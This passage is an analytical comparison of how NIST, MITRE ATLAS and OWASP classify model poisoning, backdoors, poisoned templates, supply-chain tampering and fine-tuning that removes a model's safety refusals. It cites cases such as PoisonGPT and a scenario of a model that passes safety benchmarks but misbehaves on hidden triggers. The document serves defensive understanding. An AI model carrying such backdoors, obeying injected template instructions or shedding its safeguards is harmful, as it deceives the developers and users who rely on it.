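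NIST gives fine-tuning circumvention no number. It appears in the diagram of attacks on generative AI, in the description of model control and in the glossary, but not in the index, which lists only prompt injection (.018) under misuse. It can be cited as .04, which identifies the objective but not the method. The error that NIST noted in June 2025 is probably not this omission, since that error is on the first page of the index and the misuse heading is on the second.

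By contrast, model poisoning has three numbers: .011 when the attacker wants to make a predictive model unavailable, .026 when the attacker wants to violate its integrity, and .051 when the poisoning comes through the supply chain. The last number applies to both predictive and generative systems. It is the only entry in the index for model poisoning of generative AI, although the diagram also shows model poisoning as an integrity attack.

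The three numbers exist because NIST mixes objectives (availability and integrity) with a route by which an attack reaches its victim (the supply chain). A supplier who plants a backdoor in an image classifier violates its integrity through the supply chain, so both .026 and .051 apply. Data poisoning, however, has the same number, .013, under availability and integrity in the generative list. A program that counted attacks by their numbers would count three kinds of model poisoning, although the definitions describe only one, and would miss fine-tuning circumvention.

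The index has other irregularities, which suggest haste more than a deliberate omission of the new entry. It lacks two numbers that appear in the main text, .016 and .017. The second is for a narrow technique in which hidden instructions make a model carry out a slow task before it answers. Another number, .037, appears in the main text beside a general passage on attacks during pre-training and fine-tuning, but the index labels it "Training Data Attacks" and lists it under privacy. This is the index's closest entry to attacks on fine-tuning, and a reader looking for safeguard removal would be unlikely to search there.

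Fine-tuning circumvention also has no section of its own. This new entry appears as a clause in the list of capabilities, a one-line definition and a label in a diagram. The generative half of the 2025 edition has sections on supply-chain attacks, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection, each with a discussion of defences, followed by shorter ones on agents and benchmarks. The introduction lists poisoning and the two kinds of prompting attack as the attacks on generative systems that the taxonomy covers.

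The defences NIST suggests in neighbouring sections are poorly suited to fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. For supply-chain attacks, NIST recommends scanning model files, looking for backdoors inside the network and designing applications on the assumption that a model may be untrustworthy. These measures protect people who receive a model that an attacker has tampered with. For direct prompting, NIST covers the life cycle of a model with broad query access and suggests safety training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of users. But a person who downloads the weights can train the refusals away and run the model without the filters. A company that offers fine-tuning could adapt some of these measures, for example by monitoring its customers, but NIST does not discuss how.

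The omission may partly reflect a lack of good defences to recommend. *Nextgov/FCW's NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks (2025)* quoted a remark that the number and power of attacks exceed the available mitigations. But the NIST report usually offers guidance even where defences are weak. It describes targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against and cites a proof that one form of it is impossible to prevent in general, yet it still sets out what a developer can do. It could have done the same for fine-tuning.

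Another weight-level attack relies on quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. NIST cites research showing that an attacker can exploit common quantisation methods so that a model appears harmless at full precision but becomes harmful once a user compresses it. NIST discusses this attack among the remaining challenges and gives it no class or number, although it would fit under supply-chain model poisoning.

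### When poisoning takes place

The glossary of the 2025 edition defines poisoning attacks as those in which an adversary interferes with a model during its training stage, either by inserting malicious data or by modifying the training process. During this stage, the model learns parameters that reduce its error on the training data. Model poisoning is a poisoning attack carried out through model control.

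The section on model poisoning instead describes an attacker who tries "to directly modify the trained ML model to inject malicious functionality into it". On the ordinary meaning of the words, a trained model is no longer in its training stage. An attacker who changes some weights in the model file therefore fits the section's description but not the glossary's definition.

The difficulty is hard to see in the section's first example, TrojNN, because its attacker retrains a finished network, which can be described as putting the model back into training. NIST gives some support for this reading when it writes that the training stage of a generative model often consists of pre-training and fine-tuning. A supplier who fine-tunes a backdoor into a language model would then be poisoning it during training, as the glossary requires.

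This does not help with edits that involve no training. Gu and colleagues, for example, strengthened their backdoor by editing weights directly, with no learning at that step. One could stretch the training stage to cover everything before the victim starts using the model. That would include a supplier's edits, but the stage would then depend on whose training counts, as with the backdoored update to a code-writing model. The glossary describes a single pipeline, as though one organisation both trained and deployed the model, although NIST notes elsewhere that several organisations often share this work for generative AI.

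A second problem is that the two uses of model control overlap. Fine-tuning circumvention uses model control to interfere with a model during fine-tuning, which NIST counts as part of the training stage, so it meets the glossary's definition of model poisoning. Yet NIST lists the two as separate attacks. It may have been relying on the difference between injecting malicious functionality and removing a safeguard, or on the difference in objective, but neither is part of the glossary's definition of poisoning.

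The definitions also affect how common these attacks should be expected to be. Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning attacks are difficult to mount in practice because they require control over the training process. They give three documented cases: Tay, Google's spam filter and the malware-detection service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from what outsiders sent them. The remark makes sense for attackers who have to interfere with someone else's training, but it does not apply to people who have model control because a developer published the weights.

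### What became of "causative"

The 2025 edition does not use the word "causative" in its main text or glossary. It also does not cite the papers in which the Berkeley group set out its scheme. Its references include nothing by Barreno and omit the 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues. The edition does cover other work by the group, including the dictionary attack and the defence of testing each email's effect on the filter, and it cites a 2009 paper by members of the group on protecting detectors of unusual network traffic from poisoning.

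The scheme reached NIST indirectly. Vassilev and colleagues write that they want a standard terminology that unifies existing classifications. They cite two, one of them by Biggio and Roli, who had kept both the Berkeley axes and the word "causative". For poisoning, they took inspiration from a later framework by Cinà and colleagues. NIST had good reason to prefer the word "poisoning" because it was trying to establish a shared vocabulary and that name was already more common.

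NIST's scheme does not define how the old causative class relates to the new classes. Data poisoning still fits the causative class. Whether model poisoning and fine-tuning circumvention also fit depends on whether the reader defines "causative" by NIST's stage, which would include any attack during training, or by its training data control, which would exclude attackers who change the weights by other means.

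## MITRE ATLAS: classifying attacks by what adversaries do

NIST's definitions leave it unclear whether someone who alters a finished model is attacking it during training. The question hardly arises in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), which classifies attacks by tactic and technique rather than by stage. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of intruders' behaviour in ordinary computer networks. A tactic is the adversary's immediate aim, such as getting into a system or avoiding detection, and a technique is a way of achieving that aim. In ATLAS, an attack is a sequence of techniques, each serving a tactic.

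The July 2026 release has sixteen tactics and about a hundred techniques, many of them divided into sub-techniques. Fourteen of the tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK, and the other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers ways of reaching a model, and AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as training a substitute model or poisoning the target.

One of the oldest case studies shows why MITRE keeps ATLAS so close to ATT&CK. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, set out to disrupt an internal cloud service. The team entered the network with a valid account, then found and copied the model and its training data. It used these to create misleading inputs offline, which it then sent to the live service. MITRE records the whole attack, including the early steps that a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning would leave out, so defenders can see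 several earlier points at which to stop it.

ATLAS classifies an attack step by its aim as well as its method, so one technique can appear under several tactics. "Evade AI Model" mostly means giving a model an input that causes a wrong output. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks did this to hide malicious web traffic from a detector, which MITRE records as Defense Evasion. Two people in China did it to get past a face-recognition check and into a tax system, which counts as Initial Access. A group at Berkeley did it to make translation services produce wrong or vulgar sentences, which counts as Impact. All three would be exploratory attacks under the Berkeley scheme of 2006.

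### From the Threat Matrix to ATLAS

MITRE, Microsoft and other organisations published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in October 2020. The seven oldest case studies in the ATLAS data are dated 23 October 2020, and MITRE added six more by mid-December. The matrix became ATLAS in 2021. The oldest techniques in the July 2026 data have a creation date of 13 May 2021.

Two of the thirteen early case studies involve poisoned training data. MITRE breaks the attack on the chatbot Tay into four steps:

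1. The attackers reached the model by sending it tweets (AI Model Access).
2. They exploited the fact that Tay learned from its conversations, which MITRE treats as a compromise of the data supply chain (Initial Access).
3. They repeated offensive language, often through a "repeat after me" command, until it skewed the training data (Persistence).
4. Tay began to produce such language unprompted when talking to other users (Impact).

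In the other case, someone uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service through which security companies share malware samples. Most of the copies would not run, but several companies' systems learned to classify them as ransomware. MITRE again files the poisoning under Persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold after restarts or password changes. What a model has learned can likewise outlast the attacker's access. NIST instead classifies poisoning by the damage it does, such as a loss of availability or integrity.

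None of the thirteen uses AML.T0018, the technique for tampering with a model, although it is one of the oldest techniques in ATLAS. The first case study whose summary describes such tampering entered the collection in February 2022. MITRE therefore probably based the technique on published research, which was already plentiful by 2021.

### From "Backdoor ML Model" to "Manipulate AI Model"

MITRE first called AML.T0018 "Backdoor ML Model" and probably renamed it "Manipulate AI Model" in April 2025. An earlier copy of MITRE's data, which includes entries dated 12 March 2025, still uses "ML" in most of its names. On 9 April, MITRE revised most of its tactics and added a sub-technique on malware to AML.T0018. The new name also widened the technique beyond backdoors, which need a trigger, to include manipulation that may make a model perform worse on everything.

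| Sub-technique (2026 name) | Created | What the adversary changes | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison AI Model | 13 May 2021 | The weights | Demonstrated |
| Modify AI Model Architecture | 13 May 2021 | The model's layers and operations | Demonstrated |
| Embed Malware | 9 April 2025 | Code stored in the model file | Realized |
| Modify Prompt Construction Logic | 31 July 2026 | Templates and settings packaged with the weights | Demonstrated |

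The last column gives MITRE's grade for each technique. The grades run from "feasible" through "demonstrated" to "realized", which evidently means that real attackers have used the technique.

An adversary who modifies a model's architecture can add or remove layers, or insert a small network that takes over when it detects a trigger. This creates a backdoor, though every original weight may be unchanged. In the February 2022 case study, researchers examined AI models inside Android apps and found 54 apps vulnerable to this kind of attack, including some for recognising banknotes and authenticating faces.

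MITRE added embedded malware to ATLAS weeks after NIST dropped its subsection on unsafe model files. Both decisions fit the bodies' purposes. NIST covers attacks that exploit machine learning itself, which embedded malware does not do. The malware still belongs in ATLAS, a catalogue of adversary behaviour, because attackers can use a model file that runs code when opened to get into a network.

An older version of AML.T0018, from between April 2025 and July 2026, is still on the *Manipulate AI Model* page of D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences. D3FEND has no matching defences for the technique yet. In the older version, adversaries "directly manipulate an AI model" by changing its weights or architecture or by embedding malware. On 31 July 2026, MITRE rewrote the definition to cover "an AI model artifact or its bundled components". An artifact here is the package that people download, which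 may contain much more than weights.

The new wording came with a sub-technique for prompt-construction logic. The software that runs a language model uses a template to assemble the model's full input. The template marks which parts come from the developer and which from the user, and may add standing instructions. GGUF, a widely used file format, stores this template in the same file as the weights. An adversary can edit the template so that it adds hidden instructions when a certain word or situation occurs, then redistribute the file.

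Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe demonstrated this attack, and MITRE added their case study on the same day as the sub-technique. The researchers tested eighteen models from seven families, using four programs for running them. The altered templates could change the models' answers, redirect the tools they used, leak sensitive data and put the attacker's code into software the models wrote. Someone who compared the weights with the developer's would find no difference.

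This attack changes what the model reads but not its training, so it would be exploratory in the Berkeley scheme. Embedded malware does not need the model to learn or predict anything. AML.T0018 therefore groups attacks from several older classes that share only the adversary's tampering with the package. This grouping is reasonable for someone deciding whether to trust a download, but it does not show whether an attack is causative.

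### One entry for several ways of changing weights

Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) is the sub-technique closest to the causative class. MITRE defines it as manipulating a model's weights to change its behaviour or performance. The adversary may edit the weights directly, train the model on poisoned data, fine-tune it further or otherwise interfere with its training. The change may affect particular categories, topics or facts, or make the model worse in general.

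This definition covers several attacks that fit awkwardly under NIST's. Both steps of the traffic-sign attack by Gu and colleagues, training on altered images and then editing weights, fit AML.T0018.000, so classifying the attack doesn't require deciding whether the editing took place during training. TrojNN also fits, as does model replacement in federated learning, which interferes with training.

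But the definition also combines attacks that call for different defences, since screening training examples cannot stop someone who edits the finished weights.

MITRE has a separate technique, Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020), for adding, removing or changing examples and labels, and for manipulating how a developer collects data or feedback. The most natural division is that AML.T0020 applies when the adversary can corrupt only the data a victim will train on, and AML.T0018.000 applies when the adversary has the model itself. MITRE does not state this rule, and "training the model on poisoned data" could describe either situation.

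An analyst could record the supplier's backdoored update to a code-writing model as data poisoning, model poisoning or both. Recording both does little harm in an account of one incident and may be more informative. But the choice would matter to anyone using ATLAS to count how often each kind of attack occurs.

The entries on triggers have a similar problem. Insert Backdoor Trigger, AML.T0043.004, covers the step after poisoning, when the adversary puts the trigger into an input. MITRE says adversaries use it together with Poison AI Model, but lists it as applying only to predictive AI. The supplier's customer would be using generative AI, so ATLAS has an applicable entry for poisoning their model but not for triggering the backdoor.

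MITRE also uses the term "model poisoning" inconsistently. A 2026 case study describes an AI agent that connects to an outside tool whose description contains hidden instructions. MITRE calls this "model poisoning" in the summary, but the attack does not meet the definition of AML.T0018.000, because the instructions reach the model as input and its weights stay the same.

### How a poisoned model reaches its victim

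MITRE has separate entries for delivering an altered model, which harms nobody else until somebody uses it. The oldest is Model (AML.T0010.003), a sub-technique of AI Supply Chain Compromise that dates from May 2021. The typical victim downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on a small private dataset. The adversary may have compromised the download with ordinary malware or with an attack on the model itself. MITRE has hardly changed the entry's wording since the earlier copy, apart from replacing "machine learning" with "AI".

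That copy lists the entry under Initial Access. A model that the victim installs gives the adversary a way in, much like an infected email attachment. AML.T0018 separately covers what the adversary did to the model. NIST puts both the delivery and the tampering in one class, supply-chain model poisoning (.051).

ATLAS also used to have a technique called Publish Poisoned Models (AML.T0058), for the step in which the adversary puts the altered model where victims will find it. Neither it nor AML.T0019, the equivalent for datasets, still appears in the July 2026 data. On 31 July MITRE created a broader technique, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115), with sub-techniques for datasets, models and the tools that AI agents use. The sub-technique for models, AML.T0115.001, covers altered weights, architecture, settings and code, so it follows the wider definition of AML.T0018.

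Other entries cover ways of winning a victim's trust. In a "rug pull", the adversary publishes a sound component, waits until people rely on it and then replaces it with a malicious version. In reputation inflation, the adversary builds up an honest-looking record of downloads and past projects. The adversary may also take over an abandoned name. Researchers at Unit 42, a security team at Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker could re-register a deleted Hugging Face account and publish a malicious model at the old address. Software that still pointed there would fetch the malicious model.

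PoisonGPT shows how these entries fit together. In July 2023 researchers at Mithril Security, a security company, demonstrated an attack on the supply of open language models, and MITRE added the case that October. OWASP has also used it as an example. The summary describes a short chain of events, and the July 2026 data has an entry for each:

1. The researchers took an open-source language model that its developer had already trained (Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Models, AML.T0002.001).
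2. They altered it so that it returned a false fact (Poison AI Model, AML.T0018.000).
3. They uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face (Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models, AML.T0115.001).
4. Users could then have downloaded it in good faith (AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model, AML.T0010.003).
5. Those users could have received and spread misinformation (External Harms, AML.T0048).

The last two steps are hypothetical. MITRE classes the case as an exercise and names Hugging Face users as the target, but there is no report in the summary of anyone being deceived. The case shows that this attack route was available in 2023, which is weaker evidence than an attack with victims.

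Unlike a single label, the chain shows a defender which steps of an attack someone could have stopped. Mithril's researchers altered the model on their own computers, where no one else could have prevented it. Hugging Face could have acted when the researchers uploaded the model, and a user could have checked where the file came from before installing it.

### An uncensored model as a tool

MITRE describes safeguard removal mainly in two places outside AML.T0018. One is Generative AI (AML.T0016.002), created on 12 March 2025. It is part of Obtain Capabilities, which covers acquiring software to use in an operation. Adversaries may want a language model to write phishing messages, produce fake video or generate malicious commands. They can run an open model on their own machines or use a hosted one, and may first have to get around the model's restrictions.

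Some models are already "uncensored", meaning they produce content without such restrictions. According to MITRE, people make them by fine-tuning away a model's safety training or by making targeted changes that stop it from refusing requests. Some people build uncensored models for security work, including defence, and adversaries can abuse these. Others design and advertise models specifically for crime.

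In this entry, the model is a tool, and the victim is whoever the adversary uses it against. The data reflects this in a field that lists the kinds of system to which a technique applies. The field lists predictive, generative and agentic AI for AML.T0018, but only "Enterprise", an organisation's ordinary computer systems, for AML.T0016.002. In the case studies, MITRE files the acquisition of other software under Resource Development, a tactic for preparations that usually take place before the adversary touches the victim's network.

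The other description is in LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), which dates from October 2023. The entry is mostly about prompts, but it also covers changing a model's weights or removing parts of the model to create a jailbroken version. The methods listed include fine-tuning to reduce refusals, targeted editing, and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model. Here the model is the target, and the entry applies to generative and agentic AI.

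ATLAS again classifies the act by the adversary's aim. MITRE says an adversary may jailbreak a model for Defense Evasion, to get past its guardrails and obtain harmful content; for Privilege Escalation, to make an AI agent use tools on their behalf; or for Command and Control, to send orders through an agent on a victim's system. Fine-tuning a downloaded model to remove its refusals and then using it to write phishing emails fits both LLM Jailbreak and Generative AI. The fine-tuning also fits the literal wording of Poison AI Model, because it is done to change the model's behaviour.

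Three numbered ATLAS entries could apply to fine-tuning circumvention, but none is reserved for it, and MITRE does not specify which should take priority. NIST, by contrast, gives it its own name. MITRE's classification also does not depend on the difference between fine-tuning and editing. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* is cited for fine-tuning in one entry and for targeted manipulation in another.

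Attacks through fine-tuning APIs are harder to classify. ATLAS's LLM Jailbreak entry covers changes to the weights only for open-source models and for cases where the adversary has "full access" to the target. A customer who fine-tunes a company's model through an API fits neither case. The Generative AI entry is broad enough to include a model altered this way, but it doesn't mention fine-tuning APIs, while NIST's definition of model control does.

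The classification depends heavily on the person who downloads the model, as PoisonGPT and uncensored models show. MITRE notes that people share uncensored models on Hugging Face. Their makers may download an open model, edit its weights and upload the result, as Mithril's researchers did. But someone who downloads an uncensored model usually knows what it is and wants it for that reason. The model may help them harm others, whereas PoisonGPT would have harmed the people who downloaded it. This distinction is useful to an investigator, and it does not depend on how anyone changed the weights.

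### What the case studies record

By the end of July 2026 ATLAS had 68 case studies. MITRE classes 18 as incidents and 50 as exercises, in which researchers carried out or demonstrated an attack. Seven of the summaries describe someone altering a model or the files packaged with it, or finding that an attacker could:

| Case study | Added | Type | What the researchers or attackers did |
|---|---|---|---|
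| Backdoors in mobile apps | February 2022 | Exercise | Found 54 apps whose models were open to an inserted network |
| PoisonGPT | October 2023 | Exercise | Altered a language model to return a false fact |
| Organization Confusion on Hugging Face | April 2025 | Exercise | Posed as companies and showed that malware could be put in a model |
| Model tampering through container registries | April 2025 | Exercise | Found exposed stores of software, many of which outsiders could alter |
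| Malicious Models on Hugging Face | April 2025 | Incident | Uploaded models containing malware |
| Poisoned GGUF templates | July 2026 | Exercise | Hid instructions in a model's template |
| Model Namespace Reuse | July 2026 | Exercise | Reclaimed old names to deliver models containing malware |

The only incident among the seven involves malware. Researchers at ReversingLabs, a security company, found models on Hugging Face that gave an attacker control of any computer that loaded them. The attackers had apparently damaged the files on purpose. The malicious code ran before loading failed, but the site's scanner missed the code because the scanner needed to read the whole file. This matches the grades of "realized" for Embed Malware and only "demonstrated" for Poison AI Model. The parent technique, AML.T0018, is also graded "realized", which could give the false impression that attackers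 are known to have used every method under it.

Attackers have poisoned models through data, as they did with Tay. But no incident summary describes an attacker who fine-tuned someone else's model or edited its weights. Such attacks may be rare, or they may be hard to notice because a well-made backdoor barely affects a model's ordinary performance. Malware, by contrast, makes network connections that security software can detect.

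No summary describes anyone removing a model's refusals by changing its weights. The closest cases reached a similar result by other means. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used stolen customer credentials and its own software to get around the guardrails on Microsoft's hosted OpenAI models, then sold or supplied access to people who made sexual images of celebrities. Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on the outputs of its model Claude. MITRE notes that models copied this way lack the original's safeguards.

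The lack of cases is weak evidence that safeguard removal is rare. A security company or the affected business investigated and reported most incidents in ATLAS, but a person who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home leaves no intrusion to investigate. MITRE nevertheless grades Generative AI as "realized" and cites reports of criminals using uncensored models. Investigators are more likely to find such a model when someone uses it in a crime, and by then it is one of the adversary's tools.

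## OWASP: classifying attacks by the risk to whoever builds the application

While MITRE follows an adversary from step to step, OWASP writes its lists for a possible victim, the developer who builds an application around a language model, usually one that someone else trained. Most developers cannot fix every weakness at once, so OWASP ranks the ten risks that matter most to them.

OWASP has published three editions of its Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications. The first came out in 2023, and the second, which OWASP calls the 2025 edition, is dated 18 November 2024. OWASP (2026) released the third on 3 August 2026 and credits it to hundreds of AI security experts.

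### How OWASP chooses ten risks

Volunteers propose the entries. For the first edition, they spent about a month writing up 43 possible threats, then cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. Small teams then revised each entry, and OWASP invited public comment. A threat could be included even if no attack had been recorded. According to ReversingLabs (2026), OWASP's project leaders say every edition has relied on the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

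In 2026 OWASP checked that judgement against incidents for the first time. *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide by Respan, which sells tests of AI applications, describes the method. OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. On a hypothetical 10-point scale, a risk that scored 9 with voters and 1 on the incidents would average 7 and rank above a risk that scored 6 on both.

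The vote and the incident record differed most on two risks. Voters put prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from Invicti, another security company, reports that OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect": teams work hard to block prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks appear in the databases. That is plausible, but the low count could also mean that voters overrate the risk. Misinformation, meaning false output that people or other software act on, came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. It rose from ninth place to seventh on the list.

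The incident record is probably a poor guide to weight-level attacks. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in particular software and, like MITRE's case studies, are likely to miss a well-hidden backdoor or a model that someone altered at home. OWASP gives the vote enough weight to keep such risks on the list even when few cases are on record, so their rank mostly reflects how worried practitioners are.

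OWASP merges risks to keep the list at ten. The 2023 edition had a separate entry for model theft, which OWASP later moved into Unbounded Consumption, an entry on excessive use of a model. This grouping suits developers, who can limit queries both to control costs and to stop someone from copying the model through its answers. It fits less well when an intruder steals the file of weights, because that theft requires no queries. In 2026 OWASP again put new attacks into existing entries. Respan reports that OWASP argued thin new categories would have split up the list without improving it. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary from the security company Mend.io, calls this the right editorial decision.

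### "Data and Model Poisoning"

Two entries deal with weight-level attacks, and both have changed their names and ranks:

| Edition | Poisoning | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LLM03 Training Data Poisoning | LLM05 Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| 2025 | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM03 Supply Chain |
| 2026 | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 Supply Chain |

OWASP's numbers are ranks, so the same number can refer to different risks in different years. LLM04 was denial of service in the 2023 edition, poisoning in 2025 and the supply chain in 2026. A security report that cites LLM04 without a year could refer to any of the three. MITRE, by contrast, kept the number AML.T0018 when it renamed that technique.

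The 2025 edition added the word "model" to the title of the poisoning entry. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* describes the earlier category as "focused solely on data poisoning". Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* mainly emphasizes the stages the entry now covers, from pre-training to the retrieval of outside documents, but also notes the new material on models from shared repositories. The final 2023 text already covered fine-tuning data, so the material on shared models is the larger change.

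OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines data poisoning but not model poisoning. It describes data poisoning as the manipulation of "pre-training, fine-tuning, or embedding data" so that the model ends up with security flaws, hidden triggers or bias. (Embedding turns text into lists of numbers, which an application can use to search documents by meaning.) The closest passage to a definition of model poisoning is a paragraph on models from shared repositories, which can carry "risks beyond data poisoning". Its example is malware in a model file, which need not change any weights. OWASP also says that poisoning can create a backdoor, but does not distinguish backdoors that come from training data from those that come from edited weights.

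OWASP also calls data poisoning "an integrity attack" because tampering with training data affects a model's ability to make accurate predictions. This definition of integrity is broader than that of the Berkeley group, which classed the dictionary attack on SpamBayes as an attack on availability. Under OWASP's wording, it would be an integrity attack because it made the filter's predictions less accurate.

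Accuracy is a poor test for safeguard removal because a model fine-tuned to stop refusing may answer ordinary questions as accurately as before. The entry also lists harmful outputs and damage to a model's "ethical behavior" among the results of poisoning, which better describes a model without refusals. But OWASP attributes those results to manipulated data, so removing refusals by editing the weights falls outside the definition even if the resulting model behaves the same way.

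The practical advice in LLM04 is mostly about data too. All five common examples concern what goes into a model or which sources it can reach. OWASP recommends tracking where data came from, vetting the companies that sell it and keeping a record of every version of a dataset. It also recommends monitoring the training and analysing the model's behaviour, which might reveal some weight-level attacks. The ten measures do not include comparing a model file with the developer's original, which is the most direct way to find an edited weight.

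OWASP suggests testing a model's robustness with "adversarial techniques, such as federated learning". This is odd because federated learning is a method for training models, not testing them. It also makes model replacement attacks possible.

### Adapters, merged models and downloads

OWASP covers direct editing of weights in the neighbouring entry, *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, which warns that poisoned datasets or "direct model tampering" can produce a vulnerable model. It names ROME, a method for editing a particular fact in a model's weights, and gives PoisonGPT as a real case. OWASP acknowledges that LLM03 and LLM04 overlap and says that LLM03 concentrates on the supply chain. A developer who wants to know about model poisoning therefore needs both entries, and LLM03 explains it more clearly, although only LLM04 has "poisoning" in its title.

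LLM03 also covers ways of sharing parts of models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. Developers can download an adapter and attach it to a model that is already running. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker infiltrates a supplier and alters an adapter during production, which gives the attacker a hidden way into any system that later uses it. Checking the original model's hash would not reveal the change, because the attacker never touches that file, so the developer would have to check the adapter as well.

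Model merging combines the weights of several models into one. OWASP notes that merged models have topped a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, and warns that attackers can use merging to get around reviews. For example, a developer might trust a merged model because someone reviewed its best-known component, even though another component contained a backdoor. Services that convert models between file formats are also vulnerable. OWASP cites work by the security company HiddenLayer on how an attacker could use such a service to insert malware into a publicly available model.

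OWASP warns that inspecting a downloaded model's file gives little assurance that it is safe, and that the documentation on a model's page offers "no guarantees on the origin of the model". An attacker can take over a supplier's account or open one with a similar name. In another scenario, after the model WizardLM disappears from public download, an attacker publishes a fake under the same name, containing malware and backdoors, to target people still looking for the original.

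For these risks, OWASP recommends using models from verifiable sources and checking them with hashes and digital signatures. It also advises developers to test a model on the tasks they plan to use it for, since a supplier can fine-tune a model to pass published benchmarks. This testing matters because hashes and signatures can show that a file is the one the supplier released, but not that the supplier is honest.

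OWASP's scenarios illustrate risks but are less reliable as a record of attacks. OWASP says a real attack on AI models in Android apps affected 116 apps, including some that recognise cash or authenticate faces. In a case study on what appears to be the same research, MITRE counts 54 vulnerable apps and classifies the work as an exercise. Either figure would support the same advice to developers.

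### Safeguard removal in the 2025 and 2026 editions

In one LLM03 scenario, an attacker removes a model's safeguards as one step in defrauding the people who download it. The attacker fine-tunes a popular open model to remove key safety features and perform well on insurance tasks. The attacker also ensures that it scores highly on safety benchmarks and misbehaves only in response to narrow triggers. Companies then find the model on Hugging Face and install it because they trust the scores.

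Neither LLM03 nor LLM04 describes a user who removes a model's safeguards in order to use it without them. However, the references for LLM03 include a paper on removing safeguards from a closed model, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback).

The omission makes sense because the list is for people who build applications. Developers who deliberately remove a model's refusals know what they have done, and any harm is likely to fall on other people, so the removal doesn't belong in a list of threats to the developers' own applications. A company that sells fine-tuning does have to worry about such customers, but most of the list's readers build on models and do not sell access to them.

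Respan reports that the poisoning entry in the 2026 edition now includes "fine-tuning subversion", in which someone uses fine-tuning to remove safety behaviour or install triggers. Taken literally, this covers a customer who fine-tunes a model to remove refusals for personal use. The pairing of removed safeguards with triggers also closely matches the insurance scenario, in which the attacker deceives whoever installs the model.

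The remedies suggest that OWASP still has the deceived developer in mind. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026), a guide for security testers, summarises the new entry as an adversary corrupting data or model artifacts so that harmful behaviour is "baked in". The developer then has to recheck the data, retrain the model or replace it. These remedies help someone who wanted a sound model and got a bad one, but not when someone has removed the refusals on purpose. That person does not want to restore them, and the model's original developer cannot retrain a copy on someone else's computer.

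OWASP has also broadened "poisoning" to mean, roughly, that an attacker has corrupted something a system relies on. The 2026 entry includes corrupted documents that an application retrieves while in use, which can change a model's answers without changing its weights. A separate OWASP list for AI agents, announced in December 2025, has an entry on poisoning an agent's memory and context.

### The Machine Learning Security Top 10

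OWASP's earlier Machine Learning Security Top 10, a 2023 draft, covers learning systems in general, including image classifiers. It has separate entries for data poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates the training data, and model poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates the model's parameters. Editing weights without training clearly fits the second entry, but it has no clear place in LLM04.

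Two more entries make the division less clear. The supply-chain entry covers attacks through outside components, including models. The transfer-learning entry, which concerns reusing a model trained for one task on another, describes an attacker who trains a model on one task and fine-tunes it on a second so that it misbehaves. The backdoored update to a code-writing model could plausibly go under data poisoning, model poisoning or the supply chain, and also under transfer learning if the supplier had first trained the model for something else.

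The transfer learning entry also fits one of the best-known experiments poorly. OWASP describes the attacker as doing both the original training and the retraining, but in the traffic-sign test by Gu and colleagues, the attacker trained the US network and the victim retrained it on Swedish signs.

These overlaps matter more because OWASP is no longer refining the list, which an online overview, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, describes as dormant at version 0.3. Model poisoning is the last of the list's ten entries.

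### The AI Exchange

The AI Exchange comes closest to a systematic scheme. It is a long, open reference on threats to AI systems and the controls against them, and its entries are neither limited to ten nor ranked by vote. According to OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview*, the Exchange's contributors have supplied 50 pages for standards under the EU's AI Act and 70 for ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security. People who write standards need consistent terms, which gives the contributors a reason to be systematic that compilers of a ranked list don't have.

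OWASP sorts threats mainly by when and how an attacker reaches the system. Its *4. Runtime conventional security threats* distinguishes attacks through a model's input, attacks during development, and ordinary security attacks on a running system. Most poisoning falls under development, where OWASP groups three classes under the heading "broad model poisoning": data poisoning, development-environment model poisoning and supply-chain model poisoning. A fourth class, run-time model poisoning, falls under attacks on a running system.

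| Class in the AI Exchange | Where the attacker acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The training data | A contributor publishes pages that the developer collects |
| Development-environment model poisoning | The systems on which the developer builds the model | An intruder edits the weights before release |
| Supply-chain model poisoning | A model the developer obtains from others | A supplier sells a model with a backdoor |
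| Run-time model poisoning | The live system | An intruder edits the weights on the company's servers |

OWASP defines the run-time class as changing a model's behaviour by "altering the parameters within the live system itself". NIST left unclear whether changing a finished model counts as poisoning, but the AI Exchange says it does. An intruder who edits finished weights commits one kind of model poisoning before the system goes live and another kind afterwards, whether or not the edit counts as training.

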